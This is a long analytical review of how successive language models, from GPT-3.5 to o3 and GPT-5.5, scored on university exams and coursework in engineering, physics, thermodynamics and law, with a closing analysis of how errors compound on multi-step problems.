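On multiple-choice questions that included code, the score rose from 59.5% for text-davinci-003 to 81.3% for GPT-4. On those without code, it rose from 77.9% to 91.3%. The gain was larger on questions with code (22 points against 13), but the error rate fell by a slightly smaller factor (2.2 against 2.5), so by that measure GPT-4 had not improved more on questions with code than on those without.

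Savelka and colleagues examined the 67 code questions that GPT-4 got wrong. They attributed 19 of the errors to multi-step reasoning and found that another 13 questions were ambiguous. In some cases GPT-4 seemed to answer according to what a program was meant to do. For example, one program calculated a result but had the line that printed it commented out, and GPT-4 answered as if that line would run. The prompt had told the model to give only its answer, and when the researchers also asked for reasons, it corrected some of its mistakes. Its multiple-choice scores are therefore probably a little lower than they could have been.

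### From 50 courses to nine degree programmes

Borges and colleagues at EPFL gave their questions to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By majority vote over the eight prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 65.8%. The gain of 13.6 percentage points (an error ratio of 1.4 and a change in log-odds of 0.57) was not much larger than the gain at Durham.

At a pass mark of 60%, a gain of 13.6 points doubled the number of courses passed. The table below covers the 35 courses with multiple-choice questions, using the scores for each course in the paper's appendix. The last column shows how many courses GPT-3.5 would have passed if its score had risen by 13.6 points in every one.

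| Pass mark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 plus 13.6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25 courses | 31 courses | 31 courses |
| 60% | 12 courses | 24 courses | 26 courses |
| 70% | 4 courses | 14 courses | 15 courses |

How many more courses a model passes after it improves depends on how many it had narrowly failed. GPT-3.5 scored between 46.4% and 60% in 14 of the 35 courses, which put it within 13.6 points of a 60% pass mark. It was that close below a 50% pass mark in only six courses, since it had already passed most of the others. The same improvement therefore adds 12 passes at a university with a 60% pass mark and six at one with a 50% pass mark.

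Borges and colleagues report that GPT-4 passed 89%, 68% and 38% of courses on multiple-choice questions at the three pass marks, though the scores in their appendix give 40% for the last figure. On open-answer questions, GPT-4 scored at least 50% in 77% of courses, and GPT-3.5 did so in half. The open-answer rates are less reliable because 15 of the 42 courses had fewer than ten such questions, and two had only one.

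The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 varied by course. In a biology course, the multiple-choice score rose from 56% to 85%, or 14 more correct answers out of 48. In four of the online courses, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, by no more than four points.

If a degree requires students to pass every core course, their weakest course matters more than their average. Borges and colleagues grouped the courses into nine programmes, some of which were complete degrees and others only the first year of a bachelor's or a series of online courses. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed every tested course in three programmes: the physics bachelor's, the computer science master's and the online physics programme. With a pass mark of 60%, it failed at least one tested course in every programme, and its pass rate ranged from 56% of courses in the physics bachelor's to 83% in the computer science master's.

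GPT-4's lowest multiple-choice score was 35.6%, in a required mathematics course. That was nearly double GPT-3.5's 19.5%, but still a failing grade at almost any university.

The programme results cover only part of each degree. For the physics bachelor's, the team had questions from eight of the 26 required courses and one elective. It also left out labs, projects and any question that depended on an image. Filtering removed about 57% of the material it had collected. Some EPFL courses deduct marks for wrong multiple-choice answers, but the study did not. Automatic marking also adds some uncertainty. In one course, GPT-4's marks for open answers differed from the human graders' by 26 points, enough to turn a fail into a pass.

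GPT-4 did worse on questions that the instructors considered harder. On 376 bachelor's questions rated on a five-step difficulty scale, its accuracy was 38 points lower on "Very Hard" questions than on "Very Easy" ones, but only 11.5 points lower on "Hard" questions than on "Easy" ones. On 693 master's questions, which instructors had rated either "Medium" or "Hard", the difference was about 16 points.

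Two education researchers also sorted 207 questions by the kind of thinking they required, from remembering facts to analysing a problem. GPT-4 did better on questions that required remembering and understanding than on those that required applying and analysing. But the categories were hard to tell apart, and the researchers chose the same one only 51% of the time.

Making exams harder would lower students' marks as well as GPT-4's. On 197 questions with student results, GPT-4 tended to do well where students did well. But its answers were mostly or entirely wrong on some questions where students averaged between 50% and 90%, typically ones involving mathematical derivations and long calculations.

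### Which kinds of assessment went from fail to pass

In *ChatGPT versus engineering education assessment*, Nikolic, Daniel and colleagues (2023) worked through every assessment in ten engineering courses at seven Australian universities, including labs, presentations and reports, which are hard to include in a set of thousands of questions. In early 2023, ChatGPT passed introductory programming with 68.2%, mathematics with 58% and physics with 56.9%, and narrowly failed manufacturing technology with 47%. The team gave no overall mark for courses built around lab work, design or projects, but judged that a student would find it very difficult to pass three of them with ChatGPT.

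These marks apply only if a student could use ChatGPT for everything except practical lab work. In physics, closed-book exams make up 75% of the grade, so a student could not realistically have got 56.9% by cheating.

The team repeated the tests in February and March 2024 with an updated GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Its findings by type of assessment were roughly as follows.

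| Type of assessment | GPT-3.5, early 2023 | Best results, early 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online quizzes | Passed nearly all | Passed, with much higher marks |
| Calculation assignments and exams | Borderline, with help from partial credit | Clear pass in most cases |
| Programming | Passed short exercises, failed a large project | No change |
| Presentations and interviews | Could only supply a script | No change |
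| Visual work and evidence | Failed | Mostly failed, but could now build a personal website |
| Lab reports | Could write up results that a student supplied | Could also turn the data into tables and figures |
| Project reports | Passed some parts | Passed some parts, with better sources |
| Reflective writing | Mostly passed if a student added context | Little change |
| Research writing | Failed many tasks and invented references | Could pass, with a lot of prompting |

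Only research writing went fairly clearly from fail to pass. It improved because GPT-4 and the tools connected to it could find and cite real papers. Calculation work went from borderline to a clear pass because GPT-4 could use a Python program to do the arithmetic.

The mathematics tests from 2023 show how much difference that could make. The team asked ChatGPT for the eigenvalues of a three-by-three matrix with only zeros below the diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are the numbers on its diagonal, in this case 1, 2 and 3. ChatGPT described the general method correctly, then made algebra mistakes and found only one eigenvalue. It found two on another attempt and three on yet another. Students could get marks for the method even if their answer was wrong, which is how ChatGPT reached 58%.

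The programming project shows the opposite. It involved analysing a large data file under many restrictions. Several members of the team tried to get a working program from the newer tools, and all of them failed. The team had only one programming subject, so this is limited evidence about programming courses in general.

The team recorded only a pass or a fail for most written and oral work, because the markers knew that a machine had produced the answers and worried about bias. Pass/fail results can hide a large improvement. Online quizzes, for example, count as a pass in both years, although GPT-3.5 generally scored 50–70% on them and GPT-4 often scored 80–85%. Pass marks had the opposite effect at EPFL, where they made a modest gain look large.

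The lecturers who had designed the assessments also rewrote the prompts when an answer fell short, until it passed or they were sure that it couldn't. They recorded whether each pass had required no changes, minor changes or major ones. They defined a major change as one that required a student with a solid understanding of what the answer should look like. A pass with major changes is therefore partly the lecturer's work, and a student who knew little about the subject might not have managed it. The team expected its advice on protecting assessments to last only 12 to 24 months.

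### One physics course in 2023 and 2025

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on a two-semester course he had taught at Michigan State University. He graded its homework, in-class questions, programming exercises and exams much as he would have graded a student's, and found that it would have narrowly passed.

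It had five attempts at most of the 76 homework problems, and between attempts Kortemeyer gave it the kind of hints a student might get from classmates or a teaching assistant. It solved 55% of the problems, ranging from 68% in thermodynamics to 36% in special relativity. He attributed the low relativity score more to trouble with square roots than to the physics. In the exams, only its first answer counted.

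ChatGPT made calculation errors in 25 of the 51 numerical homework problems and usually couldn't correct them. In one problem, a gas with a volume of 65 m³ expands without exchanging heat while its pressure falls from 120 to 40 atmospheres. The correct new volume is 65 × 3^(3/5), or about 126 m³. ChatGPT found the right formula but calculated 82 m³. After Kortemeyer objected, its next three answers were 113 m³, 191 m³ and 195 m³.

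ChatGPT also tended to put numbers into formulas straight away. Kortemeyer told it that a car had driven north for three hours and east for four at 55 miles per hour, and asked how long a direct return would take at the same speed. The speed cancels, so the answer is √(3² + 4²) = 5 hours. ChatGPT first worked out the distance in miles and got 4.9 hours. The dialogue contains an addition mistake, because ChatGPT wrote 165² + 220² as 72,725 instead of 75,625, though Kortemeyer blames accumulated rounding errors.

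Two years later, *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (Kortemeyer, 2025) tested GPT-5 Thinking on two of the course's final exams, from autumn 2008 and spring 2009, each with 30 multiple-choice questions. The model got 27 right on the first-semester exam and 25 on the second. The course counts 28 correct answers as full marks, so these scores are 96.4% and 89.3%. Most of the mistakes were on circuit diagrams and on optics questions where students had to draw light rays with a ruler.

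Kortemeyer describes the change as a move from "D-student to A-student". The exam scores support the "A-student" part, but they are not a new course grade, because in 2025 he did not repeat the homework, programming exercises or in-class questions. The exam conditions were also easier. In 2023 ChatGPT had to produce its own numerical answers and work from written descriptions of the figures, while GPT-5 Thinking could choose from the options given and look at screenshots of the figures. The questions are less likely than most to have been in its training data, because the course software generated them with randomised details and they did not come from a textbook.

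GPT-5 Thinking also handled formulas very differently. Kortemeyer gave it a problem about a 60 kg woman standing on a scale in an 815 kg elevator, with a tension of 9,410 newtons in the cable. Before using any numbers, the model derived a formula for the scale reading, (m/M) × T, where m is the person's mass, M the total mass and T the tension. This gives 645 newtons. The formula doesn't include the strength of gravity, so the reading would be the same on the Moon. The model also avoided an easy mistake in the last part, where a 12 kg toddler replaces the woman. The toddler has a fifth of her mass, but the total mass changes too, so the reading is 137 newtons rather than a fifth of 645.

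### What a student could get without an expert's help

An experienced lecturer helped the model in both the Australian study and Kortemeyer's homework tests. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam and Ornik (2025) tested how well a student could do with as little effort as possible. They used the free version of ChatGPT to complete about 115 pieces of work from a third-year aerospace control course at the University of Illinois in autumn 2024. They call the model GPT-4, although by then the free version presumably ran mostly on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. ChatGPT scored 82.24% overall, a B, compared with a class average of 84.99%.

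| Part of the course | ChatGPT | Class average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

Puthumanaillam and Ornik got the 82.24% by giving ChatGPT the relevant lecture notes before each question and letting it try again after feedback or follow-up questions. They also tested it with no notes and one attempt per question, after retyping the mathematics in a simpler form. Scores were about five points lower on homework and three points lower on exams and projects. That would put the course mark at roughly 79%, still a comfortable pass.

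The marks in the table imply that exams counted for half of the grade, projects for 30% and homework for 20%. ChatGPT beat the class average only in the exams, where supervised students normally could not use it. On homework and projects together, it averaged about 75%, ten points below the class average.

The gap came from the projects, in which students write a program to control a simulated system and then a long report on how well it works. ChatGPT's programs usually had the basic functions but failed when the parts had to work together or handle errors. Its reports suggested advanced methods from outside the course and contained precise figures that it had made up. Giving it repeated attempts or lecture notes added only two or three points to its project scores.

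## New exams marked alongside students' answers

In the aerospace course, ChatGPT's marks could be compared with the class averages. Some lecturers go further and give a model the exam they have just written for their own students. They mark its answers by the same rules as the students' and see where it would have placed in the class.

A model can't have seen the answers to a new exam, but the exam and the class taking it change every year. If a 2026 model gets a better grade than a 2025 model did, that may be because the exam was easier or the class was weaker.

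### A thermodynamics exam that most students failed

Ninety thermodynamics students in Kaiserslautern sat an exam on 7 April 2025. They had 90 minutes, a formula sheet and a non-programmable calculator for three problems worth 41.5 points in total. 58% of them failed and one got an A. OpenAI released o3 later that month, and Loubet and colleagues gave it the same exam in German.

After some preliminary tests, the researchers settled on a prompt telling o3 that it was an expert in thermodynamics, that it should start each problem with part a) and that it should draw any plots the exam required. They sent the three problems one at a time and ran the whole exam three times. The three total scores hardly differed, unlike those of the older models they had tested.

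In the exam's first problem, a locked piston divides an insulated four-litre container in half, with 10 g of oxygen at 348.15 K on one side and 8 g of nitrogen at 288.15 K on the other. When the piston is released, the gases reach a common pressure and temperature. The total energy doesn't change, so the final temperature is the average of the two starting temperatures, weighted by the heat each gas needs to warm by one degree. The oxygen needs 9.15 joules and the nitrogen 8.32, so the final temperature is (9.15 × 348.15 + 8.32 × 288.15)/17.47 = 319.6 K.

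The last part is harder. The container cools until the pressure is 1 bar and some of the oxygen has condensed, and the student must find what fraction of the oxygen is still vapour (79%). The exam gives the volume per kilogram of liquid oxygen at that point, but not of the vapour. The student has to realise that the missing value can be calculated from the gas law. They then use the same law to find that the nitrogen takes up 2.14 litres, and conclude that the oxygen fills the rest.

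Each problem also offers some protection against early mistakes. A student who can't find the temperature in the first problem can use a false value of 333 K supplied by the exam and still earn the later marks. The same rule applied to o3.

Loubet and colleagues describe o3's result in two incompatible ways. They write in the abstract that it "solved all problems correctly", but they report in the body of the paper that it solved the first problem essentially without errors, lost points on the second for minor faults in its diagrams, and made a major mistake in the third, which is about a steam power cycle. The mistake concerned the energy of a liquid whose density the exam treats as constant. (Pumping such a liquid to a higher pressure raises its enthalpy but not its temperature.) The paper doesn't describe the mistake further.

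The body of the paper is more specific and is probably the version to trust, and it also fits the overall score. A score above 90% means o3 lost at most about four of the 41.5 points, enough for one serious mistake and a few small ones. Two parts that ask only for diagrams are worth seven points together, so a model that couldn't draw at all would have scored no more than 83%.

The claim that o3 beat every student doesn't depend on the abstract, and it is stronger than a claim that o3 beat the average. Loubet and colleagues cite an earlier test on Physics Olympiad problems in which o1-preview did better than the average candidate but much worse than the best one. They think the difference probably comes from o3's better reasoning rather than from the problems. That is plausible, but neither study tested both models.

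The paper also places o3's score among the best in more than 10,000 similar exams since 1985. This comparison is looser because it assumes that different exams over four decades were about equally hard. The markers applied the same rules to everyone, but the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which answers were o3's.

### How much instructions added on a statics exam

The model's lead over students was much smaller on a first-year exam in statics, the study of forces on structures that don't move. *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis* (Hope, Bracey and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with 705 engineering students who had averaged 75%. A customised version of ChatGPT scored 82%, which put it in the top 36% of the class.

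A "Custom GPT" is an ordinary model given standing instructions and sometimes reference files, without retraining. To choose the instructions, Hope and colleagues first gave GPT-4o and o1-preview a similar exam with several kinds of prompt. Neither model reached 70% with the bare questions. GPT-4o passed 70% when the prompt also told it to be careful with the directions of forces and angles and to keep its plus and minus signs consistent, and o1-preview did so when asked to explain every step. Both still scored below the students' 75%.

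One of the practice problems shows why such a note might help. A six-metre beam rests on support A, two metres from its left end, and support B, at its right end. A load of 20 kilonewtons per metre, 40 in total, covers the two metres to the left of A. The load tips the beam around A, so B has to hold the right end down with 10 kilonewtons, and A has to push up with 50. The newer model, o1-preview, got the size of the force at B right but said it pushed up, so it gave only 30 for A. GPT-4o answered 10 for A and 30 for B. It still got the forces wrong after seeing a solved example that was nearly identical except for the size of the load.

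The researchers then put the best instructions and some worked examples into the Custom GPT, which scored 86% on the second exam. It presumably ran on GPT-4o, as Custom GPTs did at the time. If so, customisation added more than ten points to an unchanged model, while moving from GPT-4o to o1-preview with the same prompts added little or nothing. The 82% is strong evidence that good instructions help, but very weak evidence of progress between models.

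Even the effect of the instructions is uncertain, because Hope and colleagues also gave the Custom GPT the first exam and its marking scheme as reference material for the second, which contained similar problems with small changes. The 86% is therefore closer to the result of a student who has studied last year's solutions. They don't make clear whether the Custom GPT already had those files when it took the first exam. If it did, it scored 82% with the answers available. That is possible, since the model sometimes got an answer wrong even after the researchers told it that the solution was in its files.

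All the models also had instructions to calculate in Python. Without those instructions, GPT-4o had been off by an average of 13.7% on simple multiplications of mass and acceleration.

The student averages aren't equally reliable either. Only seven students took the second exam, and they averaged 81%. On the first exam, a score seven points above the average was only in the top 36%. If marks followed a bell curve, they typically varied by nearly 20 points around the average. With a similar spread on the second exam, an average from seven students could easily be off by seven points. The seven-point lead over the 705 students on the first exam is therefore better evidence than the five-point lead on the second.

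### Law exams at Maryland

Among studies of this kind, those at law schools found both the steepest rise and the clearest pause. American law professors usually grade on a curve, so a student's grade depends on how their exam compares with their classmates'. For *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023) had the first ChatGPT answer four law exams at the University of Minnesota, with 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions in all. They mixed its answers in with the students' and graded them blind. ChatGPT averaged a C+, a low pass.

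At the University of Maryland, Andrew Blair-Stanek and his colleagues have repeated the experiment with a series of OpenAI models. GPT-4's grades in six courses ranged from a C- in criminal law to a B in two tax courses, according to the title of their 2023 paper, which is in the reading list of Wagner's *From C Student to Valedictorian* (2025). GPT-4 Turbo got grades between D and B+ at the end of 2023. In spring 2025, o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Star Law Student, Study Reveals* (Mohandass, 2025) lists o3's grades by course.

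| Course | GPT-4, 2023 | o3, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional law | C | A+ |
| Property | B- | A+ |
| Professional responsibility | not tested | A+ |
| Income tax | B | A |
| Criminal procedure | not tested | A- |
| Torts | not tested | B+ |
| Secured transactions | not tested | B+ |
| Administrative law | not tested | B |

All three courses that appear in both years show a large improvement. In constitutional law, for example, the grade rose from C to A+. The exams and classes were different, but that is unlikely to explain a change of more than two letter grades.

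The professors found specific causes for two of o3's lowest grades. On one exam, o3 answered as if the *Chevron* doctrine still applied. This doctrine, one of the central ones in administrative law, required courts to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overturned it in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, shortly after o3's training data ended. On the secured transactions exam, the professors forgot to give o3 an important part of the instructions.

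They also tested o3 on one exam with 70,000 words of the professor's class notes in the prompt, and it did slightly worse than without them. Jen Leonard identifies the exam as torts in *ChatGPT Gets an A+*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode. The professors stress that this is a single data point, but they think long prompts can make models less accurate.

A year later, Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave that spring's exams to GPT-5.5 and set it to reason even longer than o3 had. It got two A+s, three As, two A-s and a B+, if the second "As" in the list in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) is missing a minus sign. They concluded that GPT-5.5 "did not noticeably outperform" o3 and had arguably done worse.

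Whether it did worse depends on the value of an A+, which is 4.33 points at some universities and capped at 4 at others. The table below converts the grades to points, with 4 for an A, 3 for a B, and a third of a point added for a plus or subtracted for a minus.

| Value of an A+ | o3, all eight exams | o3, without the two explained grades | GPT-5.5, all eight exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.33 | 3.79 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
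| 4.00 | 3.67 | 3.83 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.5's average across all eight exams is slightly higher than o3's. It is lower or the same only after removing o3's grades in administrative law and secured transactions. Discounting a grade that resulted from missing instructions is reasonable, but removing two of o3's three worst grades and none of GPT-5.5's favors o3. GPT-5.5's B+ may have had an equally simple cause.

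Eight grades are too few to detect a modest change. With an A+ counted as 4.33, the two averages differ by 0.125 points, which is what a single exam would add if its grade rose by one full letter. Given how much the grades varied, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of nearly 0.6. Blair-Stanek and colleagues mention noise as a possible explanation, along with a real plateau that might match the pattern on other legal tests.

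### Essays in 2024 and 2026, and two Japanese entrance exams

Hunt and Di Miceli, in *Evaluating the performance of 3 large language models in higher education*, found no improvement over an even longer period. They gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot prompts based on coursework essays in computer science education and biomedical science, first in 2024 and again in 2026. Performance was similar in both years and did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the three chatbots. All three produced essays with weak content and too little critical analysis. They also had trouble keeping to word counts above 1,000, Gemini most of all. Copilot invented references least often.

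These were coursework tasks rather than exams, and the result applies to free chatbots. Companies often reserve their best models or longer reasoning for subscribers, so the free chatbots may have improved less than the strongest ones. Essay marks also vary between markers, which makes small gains hard to detect, so a finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that nothing changed.

Still, the flat result is surprising, because the Australian engineering study found that newer tools had become much better at finding and citing real papers by early 2024. The free chatbots may have already improved at this before Hunt and Di Miceli's first round. Critical analysis, which their markers still found lacking, is also harder to provide than a correct reference.

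Essays were also the weak point in a test on Japanese entrance exams. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that the company LifePrompt gave GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the 2026 admission papers for the two universities. The reported score on world history essays was only 25%, compared with 90% in English. GPT-5.2 got 503 of 550 points on Tokyo's science papers, including full marks in mathematics, while the best applicant got 453. On Kyoto's papers for law, it got 771 points against the best applicant's 734. GPT-4 had failed to reach Tokyo's minimum score in 2024. These papers test what applicants learned at school, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would do university-level work. The comparison with real applicants is also less direct than in the Kaiserslautern and law school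 studies, because cram school teachers marked the models' essays separately from the applicants'.

### Why the later gains look small

GPT-4's six grades at Maryland in 2023 average about 2.4 points, and o3's average of 3.79 was 1.4 points higher. Because grades stop at A+, GPT-5.5 could have gained at most another 0.54 points, so a slowdown was almost inevitable by this measure. But the ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 fell short of an A+ in six of its eight exams. The ceiling doesn't explain the results for the 2024 and 2026 essays at all, since the markers found plenty to criticise in them.

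Grading on a curve adds a further problem, because a model's grade then depends on how well the students do. Suppose that students average 60 out of 100, their marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the top 5% get an A+. A score of 80 is higher than about 98% of the class's marks and earns an A+. If the next year's students are better and average 65, the same score is higher than only about 93% of their marks and earns an A, although the answers are just as good. A newer model could therefore miss the A+ that an older model got, even if its answers were slightly better.

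Curves and percentiles also compress differences at the top. In the first of those classes, a model that improves from 60 to 70 points moves from the middle of the class to the 84th percentile, while one that improves from 80 to 90 moves only from the 98th to just above the 99th. In a small class, the second improvement may not change the model's percentile at all, because there might be no student between the two scores.

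Percentiles also depend on who else took the exam. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* argues this for the American licensing exam for lawyers, where GPT-4's rank changes with the group of candidates. Any score ranks higher in a group with many people who have failed before. The paper adds that people take the exam closed-book, while a model trained on huge amounts of text can in effect take it open-book. The same difference applies between o3 and the thermodynamics students, who had only their formula sheet.

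Comparing models with professors can avoid the limits of a student curve. Salinas et al. (2026) collected contract law questions from instructors at American law schools, along with answers from the same instructors and from language models. Other instructors read the answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They preferred the AI answer over a colleague's 75% of the time, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), and flagged AI answers as misleading or harmful far less often than human ones.

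A model that beats professors at explaining a point of law to a student might also reach the top of a student grading curve, where the curve could no longer measure further improvement. But finding every legal issue in a long exam question is a different task, so a model could win this comparison with clear and patient explanations without earning an A+ in an exam.

The expectations of a particular course may matter as much as the scale. A law exam tests the cases and doctrines that the professor taught, and a correct point from outside the course may earn nothing. After the 2025 results, Blair-Stanek and colleagues planned to give the next model the syllabus or a list of cases, to keep its answers within the course, along with any important new cases. They also planned to have the registrar mix the model's answers in with the students', so that the grading would be truly blind. If they carried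 out that plan in 2026, GPT-5.5 had better information than o3 but may have faced stricter graders, so it would be hard to tell how much of any difference in grades came from the model itself.

GPT-5.5 may not have been much better at law than o3, and other legal tests don't settle the question. On LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, the top three models in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* scored between 88.3% and 88.6% in October 2026. Scores this close could mean that progress has stopped, or only that the test is saturated. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that a language model has answered every question correctly on the LSAT, the multiple-choice admission test for American law schools. LSAT scores therefore can't rise any further, but essay exams require more than choosing the right option.

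The small number of exams and the limit at the top of the grading scale are enough to explain the pause at Maryland, so the models may have kept improving. The free chatbots' essays, however, had room to improve and apparently didn't. A much better test would be to give o3 and GPT-5.5 the same exam, with the same recent cases and instructions, and have professors grade both blind. The professors would have to record points as well as letter grades, since two answers of quite different quality can both earn an A+.

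## Multi-step problems, diagrams and the marks still lost

In physics and engineering, a marker can usually find the step where a solution went wrong, whereas law professors grade whole essays and often can't trace a grade to a single mistake. Early models lost far more marks on long problems than on short ones, partly because each extra step is another chance to make an error.

### How small errors add up

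Suppose a problem has n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. Its chance of getting the whole problem right is pⁿ. If it loses every mark from its first mistake onward, it earns the mark for step k only when it gets the first k steps right, so its expected score is (p + p² + … + pⁿ)/n. The table shows the results for ten steps worth one mark each.

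| Accuracy per step | Everything right | Expected score, all marks lost after the first mistake | Expected score, each step marked separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 76% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy per step gains nine points on one-step questions, but its chance of getting a ten-step problem entirely right rises by more than 55 points. Scores on long problems therefore lag far behind while a model makes an error every ten steps or so, and catch up quickly once errors become rare. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the chance of getting all n steps right. If ε is the error rate per step, that chance is at most e^(−εn), and very close to it when ε is small. The approximation depends only on the product εn, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors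 can solve ten-step problems about as reliably as it used to solve one-step problems.

Researchers first used this argument to explain why language models fail. *Faith and Fate* (2023) showed from similar assumptions that a model's chance of completing a long multiplication by the school method falls towards zero as the numbers get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to reach the more hopeful conclusion that a modest improvement on short questions can hide a large one on long problems. The longest problem that a model can finish half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy on each step. That is fewer than seven steps at 90% accuracy and about 69 at 99%.

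### Simple and advanced problems in Kaiserslautern

In their 2024 tests, Loubet and colleagues used 22 thermodynamics problems, 13 simple and nine advanced. In each simple problem, a gas undergoes a single change, such as compression in a cylinder. These problems are much easier than the questions in their introductory exam. The advanced problems combine several processes or machines and are slightly easier than the exam questions.

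| Model | Simple problems | Advanced problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8% | no usable answers |
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 75.9% | 40.7% |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | 72.8% | 51.9% |

GPT-4 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-3.5 on the simple problems but lost more than half the marks on the advanced ones. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 on the simple set but scored 7.7 points higher on the advanced set. No model solved any advanced problem correctly in all three runs.

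The advanced problems are longer, but length alone doesn't explain the drop in scores, so the individual steps must also have been harder. The published scores and lost marks imply about eight half-point steps in a typical simple problem and about 22 in an advanced one. If GPT-4 lost all marks from its first mistake onward, it would need to get about 97.3% of steps right to earn its 88.6% on the simple problems. With the same accuracy over 22 steps, it would score about 74% and give a fully correct answer more than half the time. It scored 47.5% on the advanced problems, and fully correct answers were rare for every model. On this calculation, length accounts for about a third of GPT-4's drop and half of GPT-4o's, and it would account for less if later steps could earn partial credit.

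The types of error fit this explanation. GPT-4 lost 306 half-points over three runs of the advanced set. The markers attributed 201 of them to "context confusion", where a model misses or forgets what the problem is about and goes off course. They attributed another 63 to wrong assumptions and only five to arithmetic, which GPT-4 could do in Python. These counts include later marks lost because of an early error, so GPT-4 went off course fewer than 201 times. GPT-4o tended to stop when it got stuck, and so lost all the remaining marks.

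GPT-3.5 lost most of its marks on the simple problems through context confusion, while GPT-4 lost none that way. Loubet and colleagues wondered whether later models would overcome the same weakness on the advanced problems. In 2025, o3 scored above 90% on a harder exam, which suggests that they did.

### One long problem, step by step

Problem 18 in the advanced set is the nozzle problem used earlier to illustrate partial credit. Equal flows of water at 300 K come from two tanks. One flow passes through a heater, and the other runs down from a tank 30 metres higher. They meet in a mixer, then pass through a 260-watt pump and a nozzle, leaving at 30 m/s, 330 K and a pressure of 1 bar. The problem asks for the total flow, the heat supplied, the temperature after the heater, and the pressures on both sides of the pump.

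The total flow is 0.6 kg/s. Warming that flow by 30 degrees takes 75,600 watts, and accelerating it to 30 m/s takes another 270. The pump supplies 260 watts and the descent from the upper tank about 88, so the heater must supply the remaining 75,520 watts or so. All of this heat goes into half of the water, which warms by 75,520/(0.3 × 4,200), or about 60 degrees, to 360 K.

To find the pressures, the student has to work backwards from the nozzle. Accelerating water to 30 m/s takes a pressure drop of 1000 × 30²/2 = 450,000 pascals, or 4.5 bar, so the pressure after the pump is 5.5 bar. The pump raises the pressure by its power divided by the volume flow, 260/0.0006, which is about 4.3 bar, so the pressure before the pump is about 1.2 bar.

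Even with the tenfold flow error described earlier, two of the five answers are right or nearly right. The pressure after the pump is right because it doesn't depend on the flow, and the temperature is almost right because the heat and the amount of water are both ten times too large. Taking away every mark after the first mistake would be too harsh here, even for a marker who looked only at final numbers.

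Some mistakes also produce results that are physically impossible. Neglecting kinetic energy was a common mistake in the Kaiserslautern tests. In this problem it would hardly change the heat, but it would put the pressure after the pump at 1 bar and the pressure before it at minus 3.3 bar. Water flowing through a mixer can't have a negative absolute pressure, so anyone who checks that result will know there is a mistake.

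### Checking, repeated mistakes and written reasoning

Sinha and colleagues state that pⁿ assumes the steps are independent and equally likely to be right, and that the model never corrects a mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true, so long problems can be harder or easier than the formula suggests.

Models can become less accurate at each step as a solution gets longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the best of these, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, completed 15 steps without a mistake less than half the time. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors afterwards. They suspect that models trained to continue a text in the most likely way tend to follow errors with more errors.

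*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a similar decline on puzzles that require a sequence of moves from one arrangement to another. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles whose shortest solution takes ten moves. If its accuracy per move had stayed constant, it would have solved 47% (0.78³) of those that take 30, but it solved 34%. Longer solutions are also harder to find, which may explain part of the shortfall. The paper predicts no such collapse on typical arithmetic word problems, which need far fewer exact steps.

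Checking its work can help a model solve more multi-step problems. If a model gets 90% of its steps right at first and then finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, it ends up with 99% right. Its chance of solving a ten-step problem rises from 35% to 90%, even though its first attempts at each step are no better. If false alarms also lead it to spoil one correct step in a hundred, the chance falls to 83%.

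Even before reasoning models existed, models criticised their own work, but this did not always help. In Kaiserslautern, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often started from a wrong assumption and then corrected it. Llama 3.1 once called its result wrong three times in a row without making progress. *AhaPro* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which models without outside feedback corrected themselves unreliably and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. The training that produces reasoning models seems to make such checks more common. *SRPO* (2025) reports that a model reflected, corrected itself and backtracked increasingly often during training.

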